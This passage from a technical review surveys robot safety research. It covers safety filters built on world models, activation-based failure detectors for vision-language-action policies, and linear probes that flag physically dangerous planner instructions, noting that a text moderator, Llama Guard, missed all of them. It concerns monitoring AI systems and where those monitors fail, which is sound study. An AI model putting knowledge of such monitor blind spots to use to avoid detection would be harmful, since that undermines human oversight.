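The car in the earlier example, which can only steer, must start turning 0.37 units before the obstacle's edge at 1 unit per second, and 0.50 units before it at 1.5 units per second. If the car is still driving straight at the higher speed when it is 0.45 units from the edge, a collision is certain. A safety value learned at the lower speed is still positive at that point, so the filter intervenes too late.

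Researchers have tried three signals for detecting prediction errors in a filter: disagreement among several predictors, a mismatch between the safety value and its training target, and the gap between the world model's predicted latent and the latent the encoder then produces.

### Disagreement among predictors

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) starts from the observation that a world model's predictions come with no warning when the situation is unlike its training data. In one example, a car drove into a region missing from the training data, and the model predicted that the car would suddenly reappear in a safe place.

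Their filter, UNISafe, adds an ensemble of networks that each predict the next latent from the current latent and the action. The networks learn from the same recordings but start with different random parameters. Their predictions tend to agree where there are many recordings and to differ where there are few. Each network outputs a probability distribution, and the filter computes

u = entropy of the averaged distribution − average entropy of the separate distributions

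If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and u is 0, even though the outcome may be random. If each network predicts a narrow distribution in a different place, the averaged distribution is much wider than any one of them, so u is large.

UNISafe treats a transition as a failure if u exceeds a threshold ε. The margin function becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ · (ε − u) }

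where κ is a positive constant. The safety value then turns negative both for states from which a known failure is unavoidable and for states from which the robot can't avoid unreliable predictions. Conformal calibration sets ε so that familiar transitions rarely exceed it. This doesn't limit how many unfamiliar transitions the filter misses, because the calibration data contain none.

In a simulated test, the car had to stay out of areas it had not entered in any of 1,000 training recordings. The UNISafe filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. When the researchers raised its threshold by 0.3, it recognised only 43% of the unsafe states.

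In another experiment, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table covers 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with plain variance instead of u | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Using plain variance, which also rises when outcomes are random, led to slightly fewer failures but left far more tasks unfinished. In a Jenga test on a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 recorded movements that had brought the tower down. The tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the original filter.

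On the slippery patch, however, u stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. The car's position, heading and steering all resembled the recordings, so the networks agreed on the same wrong prediction, that the car would move at normal speed. Cao and Bansal found no noticeable difference in u inside and outside the patch. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* describes a related failure in a driving simulator, where ensemble disagreement detected obstacles barely better than guessing, scoring 0.52 where guessing gives 0.5. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a world model's predictions can be biased even in familiar situations.

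### Checking the value against its own target

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, leave the safety value unchanged and adjust the threshold for intervening. Their method, ACoFi, first uses the critic's estimate Q of how safe the proposed action is. After the robot has acted, the next image gives a second estimate, which is the target from the safety Bellman equation:

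R = (1 − γ) · ℓ(z) + γ · min{ ℓ(z), V(z′) }

The score max(Q − R, 0) measures how far the critic overestimated safety. Suppose Q is 0.60, the margin ℓ(z) is 0.9, γ is 0.98 and the next state has a value of 0.40. Then R is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.41, and the score is 0.19.

The task policy keeps control only if Q exceeds q + γε + (1 − γ)ℓ(z), where ε is the safety value the designer wants to maintain and q is an allowance based on past scores. With ε = 0.1 and q = 0, this threshold is 0.116. Increasing q to 0.19 raises the threshold to 0.306, so the backup policy takes over earlier.

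In one test, a simulated car's speed varied at random between zero and twice its normal speed. Out of about 600 steps per run, the car spent an average of 2.0 in states whose safety value was too low with ACoFi, compared with 3.8 with a fixed threshold. In a harder navigation task, the strictest setting reduced such steps from 140 to 20 out of 1,000, but also reduced the goals reached per run from 1.16 to 0.80. Without any filter, the car reached 5.92 goals per run.

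In these counts, states are classified as unsafe based on their learned safety value. If that value is wrong, the count may be wrong too, so the results are weaker evidence than a count of collisions would be.

The score has the same weakness because Q and R both depend on a critic trained for the slower car, so they can match when both are wrong. In the example above, if the next state has a value of 0.60, R is 0.606 and the score is 0, even if a collision is already certain. In the run that Cao and Bansal describe, the score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the slippery zone, the threshold didn't adapt, and the car hit the obstacle.

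### Comparing predictions with observations

Cao and Bansal instead measure the prediction error directly. If ẑ is the latent that the world model predicted for the current step and z is the latent that the encoder produces from the new image, the error is e = ‖z − ẑ‖. It rose sharply when the car entered the slippery zone, because the car was further along than the model had predicted. At each step, the filter does the following:

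1. It encodes the new image, computes e and adds it to a list of past errors.
2. It uses the list to set a radius.
3. It predicts the next latent for the action that the task policy proposes.
4. It searches within the radius around this prediction for the latent with the lowest safety value.
5. It allows the action if that lowest value is above a threshold, and otherwise uses the backup policy.

#### Setting the radius

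The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which ACoFi also uses for its allowance. After every step, it updates a parameter αₜ:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ · (α − miss)

Here α is the target rate of misses, λ is the step size, and "miss" is 1 on steps where the error exceeded the radius and 0 on all others. With a target of 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and a parameter that starts at 0.1, a miss lowers the parameter to 0.1 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055. A hit raises it to 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.105. A miss moves the parameter nine times as far as a hit, so the two balance when one step in ten is a miss.

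With n past errors, the radius is the k-th smallest error, where k is (1 − αₜ)(n + 1) rounded up. With 99 errors and αₜ = 0.1, the radius is the 90th smallest error. After one miss, it is the 95th smallest. A second miss in a row lowers αₜ to 0.01, and the radius becomes the largest error. This ignores the errors added in the meantime, which would increase the radius further. A third miss in a row makes αₜ negative, and the formula gives an infinite radius.

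An infinite radius would include unsafe latents wherever the robot was, so the researchers cap the radius at a value calibrated on held-out recordings. The radius starts at this cap, so the filter is most cautious at the beginning, when it has little data.

#### Searching for the worst case

The search uses projected gradient descent. It starts near the predicted latent and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the safety value fastest. If a step leads outside the radius, the search moves back to the nearest point within it.

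Suppose the predicted latent has a safety value of 0.40 and the threshold is 0.15. While the model is accurate, the radius might be 0.5 and the lowest safety value within it 0.30, so the filter allows the action. After several large errors, the radius might grow to 1.5 and the lowest value within it might be 0.05, so the backup policy takes over. Far from any obstacle, all the latents within the larger radius might still have high values, so the same errors would not change the robot's behaviour. In the slippery zone, the larger radius triggered the backup policy early enough to steer the car away from the obstacle.

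If the encoder leaves out a quantity, as the maze's world model left out the block's position, e doesn't measure mistakes about that quantity. Gradient descent may also stop before it finds the lowest value.

### How much the theorem guarantees

Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the error exceeds the radius. For a new run of T steps, the share of such steps is at most

α + α_traj + ( max(α, 1 − α) + λ ) / (T · λ)

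with a probability of at least 1 − α_cal. The rates α_traj and α_cal are the error rates used to calibrate the cap. In the simulated arm experiment, α was 0.2, λ was 0.05, α_traj was 0.1 and α_cal was 0.05. For a run of 100 steps, the bound is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.17 = 0.47. The theorem therefore allows the error to exceed the radius on up to 47 of the 100 steps, and in 5% of runs on even more.

It also doesn't limit collisions. The uncovered steps could all be ones when the robot is close to an obstacle. Even on covered steps, the search uses a safety value learned from the faulty world model, so every latent within the radius can have a positive safety value even when a crash is certain.

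The cap also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. A slippery patch can violate this condition, and so can the filter itself if it steers the robot into situations absent from those runs. The adaptive rule works without this assumption, but only if its radius is unlimited. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and say it has no formal safety guarantees.

### Tests with a vase and a tomato

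In a more realistic test, Cao and Bansal had a simulated arm place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With the world model's ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the other methods'. They then made the predictions worse by changing the length of the model's time steps or delaying its camera images.

The hardware test used an arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes with each of four filters under each of three conditions, for 480 runs. Every filter prevented a significant number of failures under ordinary conditions. The table compares the filters under the altered conditions.

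| Filter | Simulated arm, altered timing | Real arm, sudden jerk | Real arm, delayed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original latent filter | More failures than Cao and Bansal's filter | Prevented few failures | At most half as many rescues as Cao and Bansal's filter |
| ACoFi | More failures than Cao and Bansal's filter | Prevented few failures | At most half as many rescues as Cao and Bansal's filter |
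| UNISafe | Fewest failures, many unfinished tasks | Prevented many failures | At most half as many rescues as Cao and Bansal's filter |
| Cao and Bansal | Highest success rate, more unfinished tasks than before | Prevented many failures | Most rescues |

In the simulation, the policy also succeeded more often with Cao and Bansal's filter than without a filter. UNISafe often classified the arm's situation as unfamiliar, so the backup policy kept taking over until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suspect that complex images and contacts make the ensemble's models disagree more often. With their own filter, more tasks went unfinished when the timing was altered, because the task policy had not learned how to continue after an intervention.

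With the tomato, UNISafe responded well to the sudden jerk, an unfamiliar action, but poorly to images delayed by ten steps (two thirds of a second). Cao and Bansal suggest that the delayed images still produced familiar latents, so the ensemble's predictions agreed but were wrong.

These tests suit their filter particularly well because the altered timing and the delays both create a gap between predicted and observed latents, which the filter measures. The hardware runs also replayed fixed movements, which avoids the stalling seen in the simulation. A run presumably counted as a rescue if the tomato didn't land outside the bin, even if the arm kept it in the dustpan. With the search, their filter needs about 40 milliseconds of computing time per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the other filters, but this is fast enough for an arm controlled 15 times a second.

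### Training against errors beforehand

A filter that reacts to prediction errors needs at least one wrong prediction before it becomes more cautious. That may be too late for a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, where the same movement can serve the egg or flip it over, depending on friction. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, prepare the safety value for bad outcomes during training:

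V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of [ min over disturbances of E[V(z′)] ] }

A disturbance is a change to the world model's predicted distribution of next latents. One network learns disturbances that minimize the safety value, while the backup policy learns actions that maximize it. The safety value therefore reflects the worst plausible outcome instead of the average one.

Two limits keep these outcomes plausible. The first caps the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the altered distribution differs from the original. The second requires the resulting latents to resemble those in the training data. Conformal calibration on held-out recordings sets both limits.

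Without the second limit, the filter became so conservative that a simulated arm never managed to slide one block onto another. The filter also made errors when Euclidean distance replaced the divergence. It classified 79% of safe states as unsafe for a simulated car whose steering reversed at random, and it missed 25% of unsafe states for a car that random disturbances pushed off course. These errors raise a doubt about Cao and Bansal's radius, which is also a Euclidean distance in latent space. But they use it for a single prediction while the robot is running, whereas Seo and Bajcsy apply the disturbance repeatedly during training, so errors can accumulate.

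With both limits in place, the filter clearly helped in the block task, where mass, friction and bounciness varied from run to run. One task policy succeeded in 44% of runs without a filter, 45% with an ordinary latent filter and 73% with the new one. The policy failed in 54%, 54% and 19% of runs, respectively.

In another test, the researchers replayed each of 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 different physical settings. The new filter reduced failures from 47% to 11%, but success rose only from 33% to 34%. Most of the prevented failures became unfinished tasks, which rose from 20% to 55%. The replayed movements couldn't adapt after the filter intervened, so a policy that can adapt might finish more of these tasks.

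For the egg, the researchers varied the friction by leaving the spatula bare or covering it with one of two kinds of tape. In these hardware tests, training against disturbances reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. The ordinary filter prevented failures on only some surfaces.

The disturbances can produce only outcomes that the world model has learned to represent. A model trained entirely at normal speed would probably give little weight to a car moving 1.5 times as fast, so a calibrated disturbance might not include that case. Cao and Bansal's filter can still detect the faster movement once it happens. A robot could use both methods, with a safety value trained for known variations and a search radius that grows after unexpected errors. Neither paper tests this combination or compares the two methods.

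## Failure signals inside vision-language-action models

The latent safety filters in the earlier sections use a world model to predict what will happen. Many vision-language-action models don't have one, but their activations may still contain signs that a task is going wrong, which a small network could detect with little computation. A warning would be useful because these policies often fail outside their training tasks. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, put typical success rates at 80–90% on familiar tasks and 30–60% on new ones. They trained a failure detector on the activations of several policies and tested it on tasks that were new to the detector.

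### From activations to an alarm

The detector, also called SAFE, takes its input from the policy's last hidden layer, just before the network turns activations into actions. Two of the policies, OpenVLA and π0-FAST, generate actions as a series of tokens, so this layer produces one vector per token. A third, π0, refines a block of future actions in several passes and produces a vector for each action in each pass. SAFE reduces these vectors to one vector eₜ per time step, for example by averaging them or keeping only the last. The researchers chose the method that worked best on held-out runs of the training tasks.

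In one version of SAFE, a two-layer network g turns each vector into a number, and the failure score adds these numbers up over time:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

The function σ maps each output to a value between 0 and 1, and the score sₜ is the running sum of these values. If the first four values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.8. In training, step t adds t − sₜ to the loss if the run failed and sₜ if it succeeded, so the fourth step would add 2.2 for a failed run or 1.8 for a successful one. A second version uses a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps, and gives a score between 0 and 1. Both versions need only one label per run, which records whether the robot completed the task.

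An accumulated score rises even in a good run, so the alarm threshold has to change over time. Gu and colleagues set it with functional conformal prediction, which extends conformal calibration from single numbers to whole curves. The threshold at step t is μₜ + hₜ, where μₜ is the average score of successful calibration runs at that step and hₜ is an allowance. If μ₄ is 1.0 and h₄ is 0.6, the threshold at step 4 is 1.6, so a score of 1.8 triggers the alarm. They choose the allowances so that a new successful run stays below the threshold at every step with probability at least 1 − α.

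This bound limits false alarms but not missed failures, because SAFE calibrates on successes, whereas Mootz and colleagues calibrated the maze filters on hazards.

### Results on seen and unseen tasks

LIBERO-10, a simulated benchmark, has ten tasks with 50 runs each. The researchers held out three tasks at random and used the other seven to train, tune and calibrate the detector. In SimplerEnv, another simulation, they used four tasks for each of two robots and held out one of the four. For the hardware test, they recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, and held out three tasks. The held-out tasks were new to the detector but not necessarily to the policies, since those tested on LIBERO had already been fine-tuned on that benchmark.

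LIBERO ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit. A detector could separate the two perfectly just by counting steps. To prevent this, the researchers evaluated all runs of a task at the length of that task's shortest run.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve for the version that adds up its outputs. This area is the probability, in percent, that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one, so guessing gives 50. The last column shows the best of the other methods in each row.

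| Policy and test | SAFE, seen tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks | Best other method, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 72.7 | 73.5 | 69.5 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 90.1 | 80.4 | 85.3 |
| π0, LIBERO | 73.5 | 73.3 | 75.2 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 89.5 | 84.8 | 74.7 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 86.8 | 64.2 | 60.3 |

Across the simulations, SAFE averaged 78.0 on unseen tasks. The best competing method averaged 73.9 by checking whether the current activations were closer to stored activations from failures or from successes, so much of the signal is available without a trained detector. In the two LIBERO rows where another method scored higher than SAFE, the top scorer required the policy to generate ten actions at every step. This makes π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower, while SAFE adds less than a millisecond. With π0-FAST, however, several methods that need only one action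 per step also scored higher than this version of SAFE.

On the real arm, the score fell by more than 20 points from seen to unseen tasks. SAFE's four-point lead there is smaller than the standard deviation across random task splits, which was about six points. On three of the five benchmarks, including the real arm, successful runs of unseen tasks also triggered more false alarms than the limit set by α.

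### One failure zone or several

Gu and colleagues argue that the activations contain general knowledge about success and failure. Their main visual evidence is a t-SNE map of π0-FAST's activations on LIBERO-10, which places similar vectors near each other in two dimensions. Activations from failed runs of different tasks gather in one region, which the researchers call the "failure zone". In one run, the activations enter this region after the robot drops a pot. The t-SNE algorithm didn't receive the success labels, so the grouping doesn't come from training on them.

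But a shared region can also mean that the policy fails in the same way on every task. According to the appendix, π0-FAST's main failure on LIBERO is that its actions become unstable and the arm moves into odd positions outside the camera's view. Images without a visible arm would probably produce similar activations whatever the task.

The maps for other policies support this narrower reading. OpenVLA often freezes or shakes mid-task, and its failures form many small clusters instead of one zone. SAFE still scored 73.5 on OpenVLA's unseen tasks, so a detector can work without a single failure zone. On the real arm, where the tasks were more varied, the map showed no clear separation between successes and failures. The evidence suggests that activations help predict failure on some new tasks. It doesn't show that the policy uses this information to choose actions, or that all failures look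 alike inside the network.

A detector of this kind depends on the network it was trained on. The π0 models for the two SimplerEnv robots have different internal feature spaces, so the researchers trained a separate detector for each. Of the five kinds of change in the first section, SAFE addresses new goals, but a new policy network requires a new detector. By contrast, the latent filter for the bag of sweets worked unchanged with three different policies.

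### Training on altered scenes and instructions

A new lamp or a differently worded instruction can also change the activations. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) kept SAFE's basic method but added contrast sets, which are runs recorded after small changes to a familiar situation. They put an irrelevant object on the table or paraphrased the instruction, then ran the policy again and recorded whether it succeeded. They used these runs both to train the detector and to set its threshold.

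The simulated tests changed the scene or the wording but held out no tasks. The tests on a real arm combined new tasks with new objects, clutter, and different lighting and starting positions. The table gives F1 scores averaged over nine values of α from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Policy and test | Alarm in every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
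| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four cases, but with π0 on the real arm, both had lower F1 scores than an alarm that goes off in every run. SAFECAST reached only 0.67 in this test, even at α = 0.9, the most sensitive setting. An alarm that always goes off is useless in practice, but it gets a high F1 score when most runs fail, because F1 does not count successful runs in which the alarm stays off.

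On the real arm, the gain in F1 came mainly from adding contrast sets to the training data. With π0, using contrast sets only in training gave an F1 of 0.58, slightly higher than the full method, while using them only in calibration gave 0.45. Detection was generally worse when Rajaprakash and colleagues pooled all the variations they had tried in simulation, including changes in lighting and table texture, than when they used only the extra objects and paraphrases.

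They also trained a detector for π0 entirely on simulated runs and calibrated it on real ones. It reached an F1 score of 0.52 on the real arm, compared with 0.48 for a detector trained and calibrated on a smaller set of real runs. This is encouraging for designers who can't collect hundreds of real failures, and it partly answers a question about transfer from simulation that Gu and colleagues left open. But these experiments don't measure unseen tasks separately, so they don't test SAFE's main result.

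### An alarm before the mistake

A failure detector can prevent damage only if it raises the alarm in time. Gu and colleagues asked people to mark the moment in each failed recording when someone should have taken over, and found that SAFE often raised the alarm before that moment. For π0-FAST on LIBERO, it flagged 40% of the failures immediately after the first time step. Nothing can have gone wrong by then, so the detector was probably responding to a difficult starting situation rather than to a mistake.

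Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested timing more strictly in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They used an AI model, Gemini, to mark when the failure began in each recording, and they counted an alarm only if it came no later than that. Their own detector, VLA-TuG, feeds activations from a layer within the policy's vision-language backbone into a recurrent network.

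VLA-TuG differs from SAFE mainly in its labels. SAFE labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including the steps after the mistake, so a detector can learn, for example, what a bowl on the floor looks like without learning what precedes the fall. VLA-TuG trains only on the steps up to the failure.

The researchers plotted the share of failures detected in time against the false-alarm rate. The table shows the area under this curve for false-alarm rates up to 40%, on a scale from 0 to 100. Alarms unrelated to the outcome would score at most 20. The researchers used 218 tasks from LIBERO-X, a larger benchmark. The SAFE scores are for its recurrent version.

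| Test | SAFE, seen | SAFE, unseen | VLA-TuG, seen | VLA-TuG, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.5 | 34.9 | 75.1 | 47.9 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 74.1 | 51.2 | 70.5 | 47.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 64.6 | 40.4 | 67.9 | 40.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 64.7 | 41.2 | 67.0 | 47.0 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 62.5 | 30.1 | 67.8 | 39.0 |
| Real arm, GR00T | 44.5 | 25.1 | 47.6 | 25.8 |

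These results weaken SAFE's claim to generalise. Its detector still beats chance on unseen tasks, but it loses about a third to a half of its score when an alarm has to come in time. VLA-TuG loses a similar share in most rows. VLA-TuG is clearly better than SAFE on new skills, such as pressing a button when no training task included it. On new combinations, VLA-TuG scored less than one point higher than the version of SAFE that adds up its outputs, which scored 46.2.

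The labels explain much of the difference on LIBERO-X. When the researchers trained VLA-TuG with SAFE's labels, its score on new skills fell from 39.0 to 21.6. On LIBERO-10, the choice of labels made no clear difference for unseen tasks. On the real arm, both detectors were only slightly better than chance on the unseen task, and SAFE overtook VLA-TuG when the researchers shifted the marked failure times by one second. Gu and colleagues' weakest result for unseen tasks also came from a real arm, with a different policy and different tasks.

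### Limiting missed failures as well as false alarms

Podolinsky and colleagues set the threshold with a method called Learn-then-Test. It aims for a threshold that satisfies

P( false-alarm rate ≤ α and early-detection rate ≥ β ) ≥ 1 − δ

For each of 181 candidate thresholds, the method calculates how likely the calibration results would be if the threshold missed one of the two targets. It accepts a threshold only if such results would be very unlikely. If no candidate passes, the method returns no threshold, and the designer knows that the detector can't meet the targets.

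It found a threshold in 7 of 14 runs on LIBERO-X with α = 20%, β = 35% and δ = 10%. All seven thresholds met both the false-alarm and detection targets on seen tasks. On unseen tasks, five met the false-alarm target and four met the detection target. SAFE's method found a threshold in all 14 runs. It kept false alarms below 20% in 11 runs on seen tasks, but in only three on unseen tasks.

This comparison favours Learn-then-Test because it leaves out the seven runs in which that method returned nothing. SAFE's bound is also an average over possible calibration sets, so it need not hold in every run. The average rates are more informative. They show that Learn-then-Test raises alarms less readily and misses more failures as a result. On unseen tasks, it had 15.5% false alarms and detected 37% of failures in time, compared with 30.7% and 47% for SAFE's method.

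The two targets also give a lower bound on the probability that an alarm is correct. If a share p of all runs fail, Bayes' rule gives

P(failure | alarm) ≥ p·β / ( p·β + (1 − p)·α )

In the LIBERO-X data, about 58% of runs failed, so the bound is 71%. For a robot that fails in 5% of runs, the same detector and targets would give a bound of 8%. A larger share of alarms may therefore be false when the policy fails less often.

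### Task failure and harm

VLA-TuG also predicts the kind of failure, using ten categories that include wrong object, failed grasp, dropped or displaced object, and no progress. For the evaluation, the researchers merged rare categories, leaving seven on LIBERO-X and five on the real arm. On unseen LIBERO-X tasks, the top prediction was correct in 20% to 26% of cases, compared with 14% by chance, and the correct category was among the top three in 56% to 60%, compared with 43% by chance. On unseen tasks with the real arm, the top prediction was correct in 22% of cases, barely above the 20% expected by chance. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest that an operator could respond to the riskiest of the three most likely categories, but at this accuracy those three would often not include the correct one.

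Even a detector that predicted these categories perfectly would not show whether anyone is in danger. A robot can miss a sponge without hurting anyone, or complete its task of delivering a cup of tea but scald someone's hand on the way. None of the three detectors learns from labels for harm. SAFE and SAFECAST use only task success, and VLA-TuG adds the time and type of each task failure and short descriptions of what the robot was doing. Of the ten categories, dropped or displaced objects come closest to physical damage, and they made up 9% to 18% of failures in the four datasets. On the real arm, more than half of the failures were missed grasps.

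The more serious gap is that these detectors can miss harm during a successful run. In the simulated microwave test of Balaji and colleagues, GR00T usually opened the door but rarely did so without damage. A detector trained on success labels would learn to give these damaging but successful runs low failure scores, and SAFE's calibration would count alarms in them as false alarms to avoid. The value functions trained on task success have the same limitation.

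The activations might still contain information about harm. A researcher could test this by training the same small network on labels for damage, near misses or contact with people. None of the three papers tried this, so their failure scores can't yet be treated as hazard scores. The work on language-model planners in the next section does include probes trained on physical danger.

### What the robot does after an alarm

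Gu and colleagues propose that the robot stop, backtrack or ask for help, but they let every recorded run continue without intervention. Rajaprakash and colleagues leave human intervention to future work.

Podolinsky and colleagues also used the alarm to trigger a correction. When the score crosses the threshold, the system pauses the policy, applies a correction chosen for the predicted type of failure, and resumes the policy. In simulation, if the detector predicts that the robot will put an object in the wrong place, the system moves the gripper slightly towards the destination. If it predicts a failed grasp, the system moves the gripper sideways. For most other failures, the policy plans again from where it is. In one example, the robot was about to put a bowl in the right-hand compartment of a dish drainer instead of the left-hand one, and the correction led to a success. The researchers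 report individual examples but no success rates, and they state that they did not evaluate the corrections. Their paper also lists two other systems from 2026, RL²-VLA and LFP, that use a calibrated alarm to decide when to steer a policy.

Detection rates alone don't show how much such a loop would help. Suppose a robot fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, and its detector matches Learn-then-Test's average rates on unseen tasks. The detector would flag 37 of the failures in time and interrupt about 140 runs that would have succeeded. A two-second pause for each alarm may be acceptable, but if each alarm calls a person, the operator may soon switch the detector off. A correction can also leave the arm in a position that the policy has not learned to handle, as happened with the bag of sweets.

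## Physical danger in language-model planners

A language model can plan for a robot by breaking a request such as "tidy the kitchen" into steps that a controller carries out. A step may look harmless as text but still cause harm in the room. "Put the spray can on the hob" contains no word that a content filter would block, but the can may burst if the hob is hot. The failure detectors in the previous section learned only from whether tasks succeeded or failed. For planners, researchers have trained detectors on labels for physical danger. Some of these detectors use a language model's activations, and others are separate models that check each step.

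### Two directions in the hidden states

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill*, asked whether language models represent physical danger differently from content danger, which is evident from an instruction's wording. (A revised version of the paper calls the two kinds physical and textual "jailbreaks".) They took 300 safe and 300 unsafe household instructions from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark for simulated robots. They classified the 113 unsafe instructions that contained any of 25 keywords as content danger, and the other 187 as physical danger.

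Each layer of a language model turns the instruction into a hidden state, a vector of activations. The simplest way to find a direction for danger is to subtract the average hidden state of the safe instructions from the average of the dangerous ones:

d = average of h over dangerous instructions − average of h over safe instructions

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with averages of (1, 1) for safe instructions, (4, 1) for content danger and (2, 4) for physical danger. The directions from the safe average to the two danger averages would be (3, 0) and (1, 3), which are 72° apart. A detector that measures only the shift along the content direction would measure an average of 3 for content danger but only 1 for physical danger. If its threshold were 1.5, halfway between the safe and content-danger averages, it would miss the typical physically dangerous instruction.

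Another way to compare the two directions is to train one linear classifier to separate content danger from safe instructions and another to separate physical danger from safe instructions, then measure the angle between their weight vectors. This angle was 75.9° for the Qwen2.5 language model with 3 billion parameters, and 77.3° for Phi-3.5-mini and 71.1° for SmolLM2, which come from other model families. Subtracting averages gave smaller angles of 49.1°, 32.9° and 58.9°, respectively, so the measured separation depends heavily on the method.

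A large angle between classifiers is also weak evidence by itself. A hidden state has many more numbers than there are training examples here, so many different weight vectors separate the examples about equally well. Two classifiers for the same kind of danger, trained on different examples, could therefore end up far apart. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues divided the 300 unsafe instructions at random into groups of 113 and 187, trained two classifiers in the same way and recorded the angle. They repeated this 200 times and calculated

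z = (observed angle − average random angle) / standard deviation of the random angles

For example, if the random angles averaged 60° with a standard deviation of 3°, the observed 75.9° would give z = 5.3, far more than chance would produce. The real test also found an angle too large for random splits to explain, but the researchers completed it only for the 3-billion-parameter model.

The test doesn't rule out an effect of the keywords. A random split mixes instructions with and without them, whereas the real split puts all the keywords on one side. "Break", for instance, appears in 34 of the content-danger instructions and in one safe instruction. The two directions may differ partly because the instructions in one group share vocabulary. The split also counts an instruction to break something as content danger, although the harm would be physical.

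### Reading one layer with PRISM

The detector, PRISM, is a linear probe on a single layer. It computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the layer's complete hidden state, w and b are learned, and σ turns the result into a probability of danger. Training uses both kinds of danger and penalises large weights, which discourages the probe from relying on chance patterns. The researchers tried every layer and kept the most accurate one. This was layer 27 of 36 in the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and layer 41 of 64 in the one with 32 billion, so each language model needs its own probe.

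The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained PRISM on four fifths of the instructions and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until they had tested it on every instruction. The "judge" is the same language model, asked to answer "safe" or "unsafe" without training for the task.

| Detector | Content danger found | Physical danger found | Safe instructions flagged |
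|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 93.8% | 81.3% | 13.7% |
| Probe trained on content danger only | 89.4% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Probe trained on physical danger only | 68.1% | 76.5% | 0% |
| Judge | 98.2% | 86.6% | 27.3% |
| Classifier using word frequencies | 94.7% | 70.1% | 19.7% |

The second row shows why a detector for dangerous wording isn't enough for a robot. Llama Guard 3-1B, a small model built to moderate text, detected none of the unsafe instructions. But neither single-danger probe flagged any safe instructions, so a lower threshold would probably have caught more unsafe instructions while raising some false alarms.

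Word frequencies alone were enough to detect 70.1% of the physical danger, so the hidden state added only about 11 percentage points, along with fewer false alarms. PRISM's advantage over the judge is also uncertain. With its threshold lowered until it flagged as many safe instructions as the judge did, PRISM found 91.4% of the physical danger, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Larger judges found more danger but raised more false alarms. The 32-billion-parameter judge found 95.7% of the physical danger and flagged 37% of the safe instructions, while PRISM on the same model found 81.8% and flagged 12%.

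The researchers repeated the procedure on two other collections, SafeText and EARBench, where PRISM was 92.4% and 82.9% accurate, respectively. They trained a new probe on each collection, so, as they also say, the results show that the procedure works on other collections but not that a trained probe transfers between them.

### New pairs of objects and places

For a more demanding test, Wang and colleagues wrote 10,000 sentences about putting household objects in various places, covering 650 pairs drawn from 48 objects and 38 places. A pair is dangerous only if a property of the object and a property of the place combine to cause harm, such as a fire, a burst container or an electrical fault. Every object and every place appears in both safe and dangerous pairs. A spray can is dangerous on a hot hob but safe in a cupboard, while a saucepan is safe on the hob. A classifier based on word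 frequencies did no better than guessing.

PRISM scored 0.905 for area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5. But sentences about the same pair appeared in both the training and test data. To measure how much a probe could gain by memorising pairs, the researchers trained a control probe on labels they had reassigned without regard to physics, and it scored 0.735. They then put all sentences about each pair in either the training or the test data, so that every test pair was new to the probe. PRISM's score fell to 0.718 and the control's to 0.398.

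The control scores below 0.5 because of how the researchers balanced the data. Suppose an object appears in two safe places and two dangerous ones, and one of the dangerous pairs is in the test set. Two of the three pairs left for training are safe, so a probe that uses only the object tends to predict "safe" and gets the test pair wrong. The fair baseline for 0.718 is therefore the control's 0.398 rather than the usual 0.5, and the gap is good evidence that the hidden state contains some information about how objects and places interact.

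The next table covers a sample of 2,000 sentences, with all pairs still new to PRISM.

| Detector | Dangerous sentences missed | Safe sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 31.0% | 34.9% | 67.1% |
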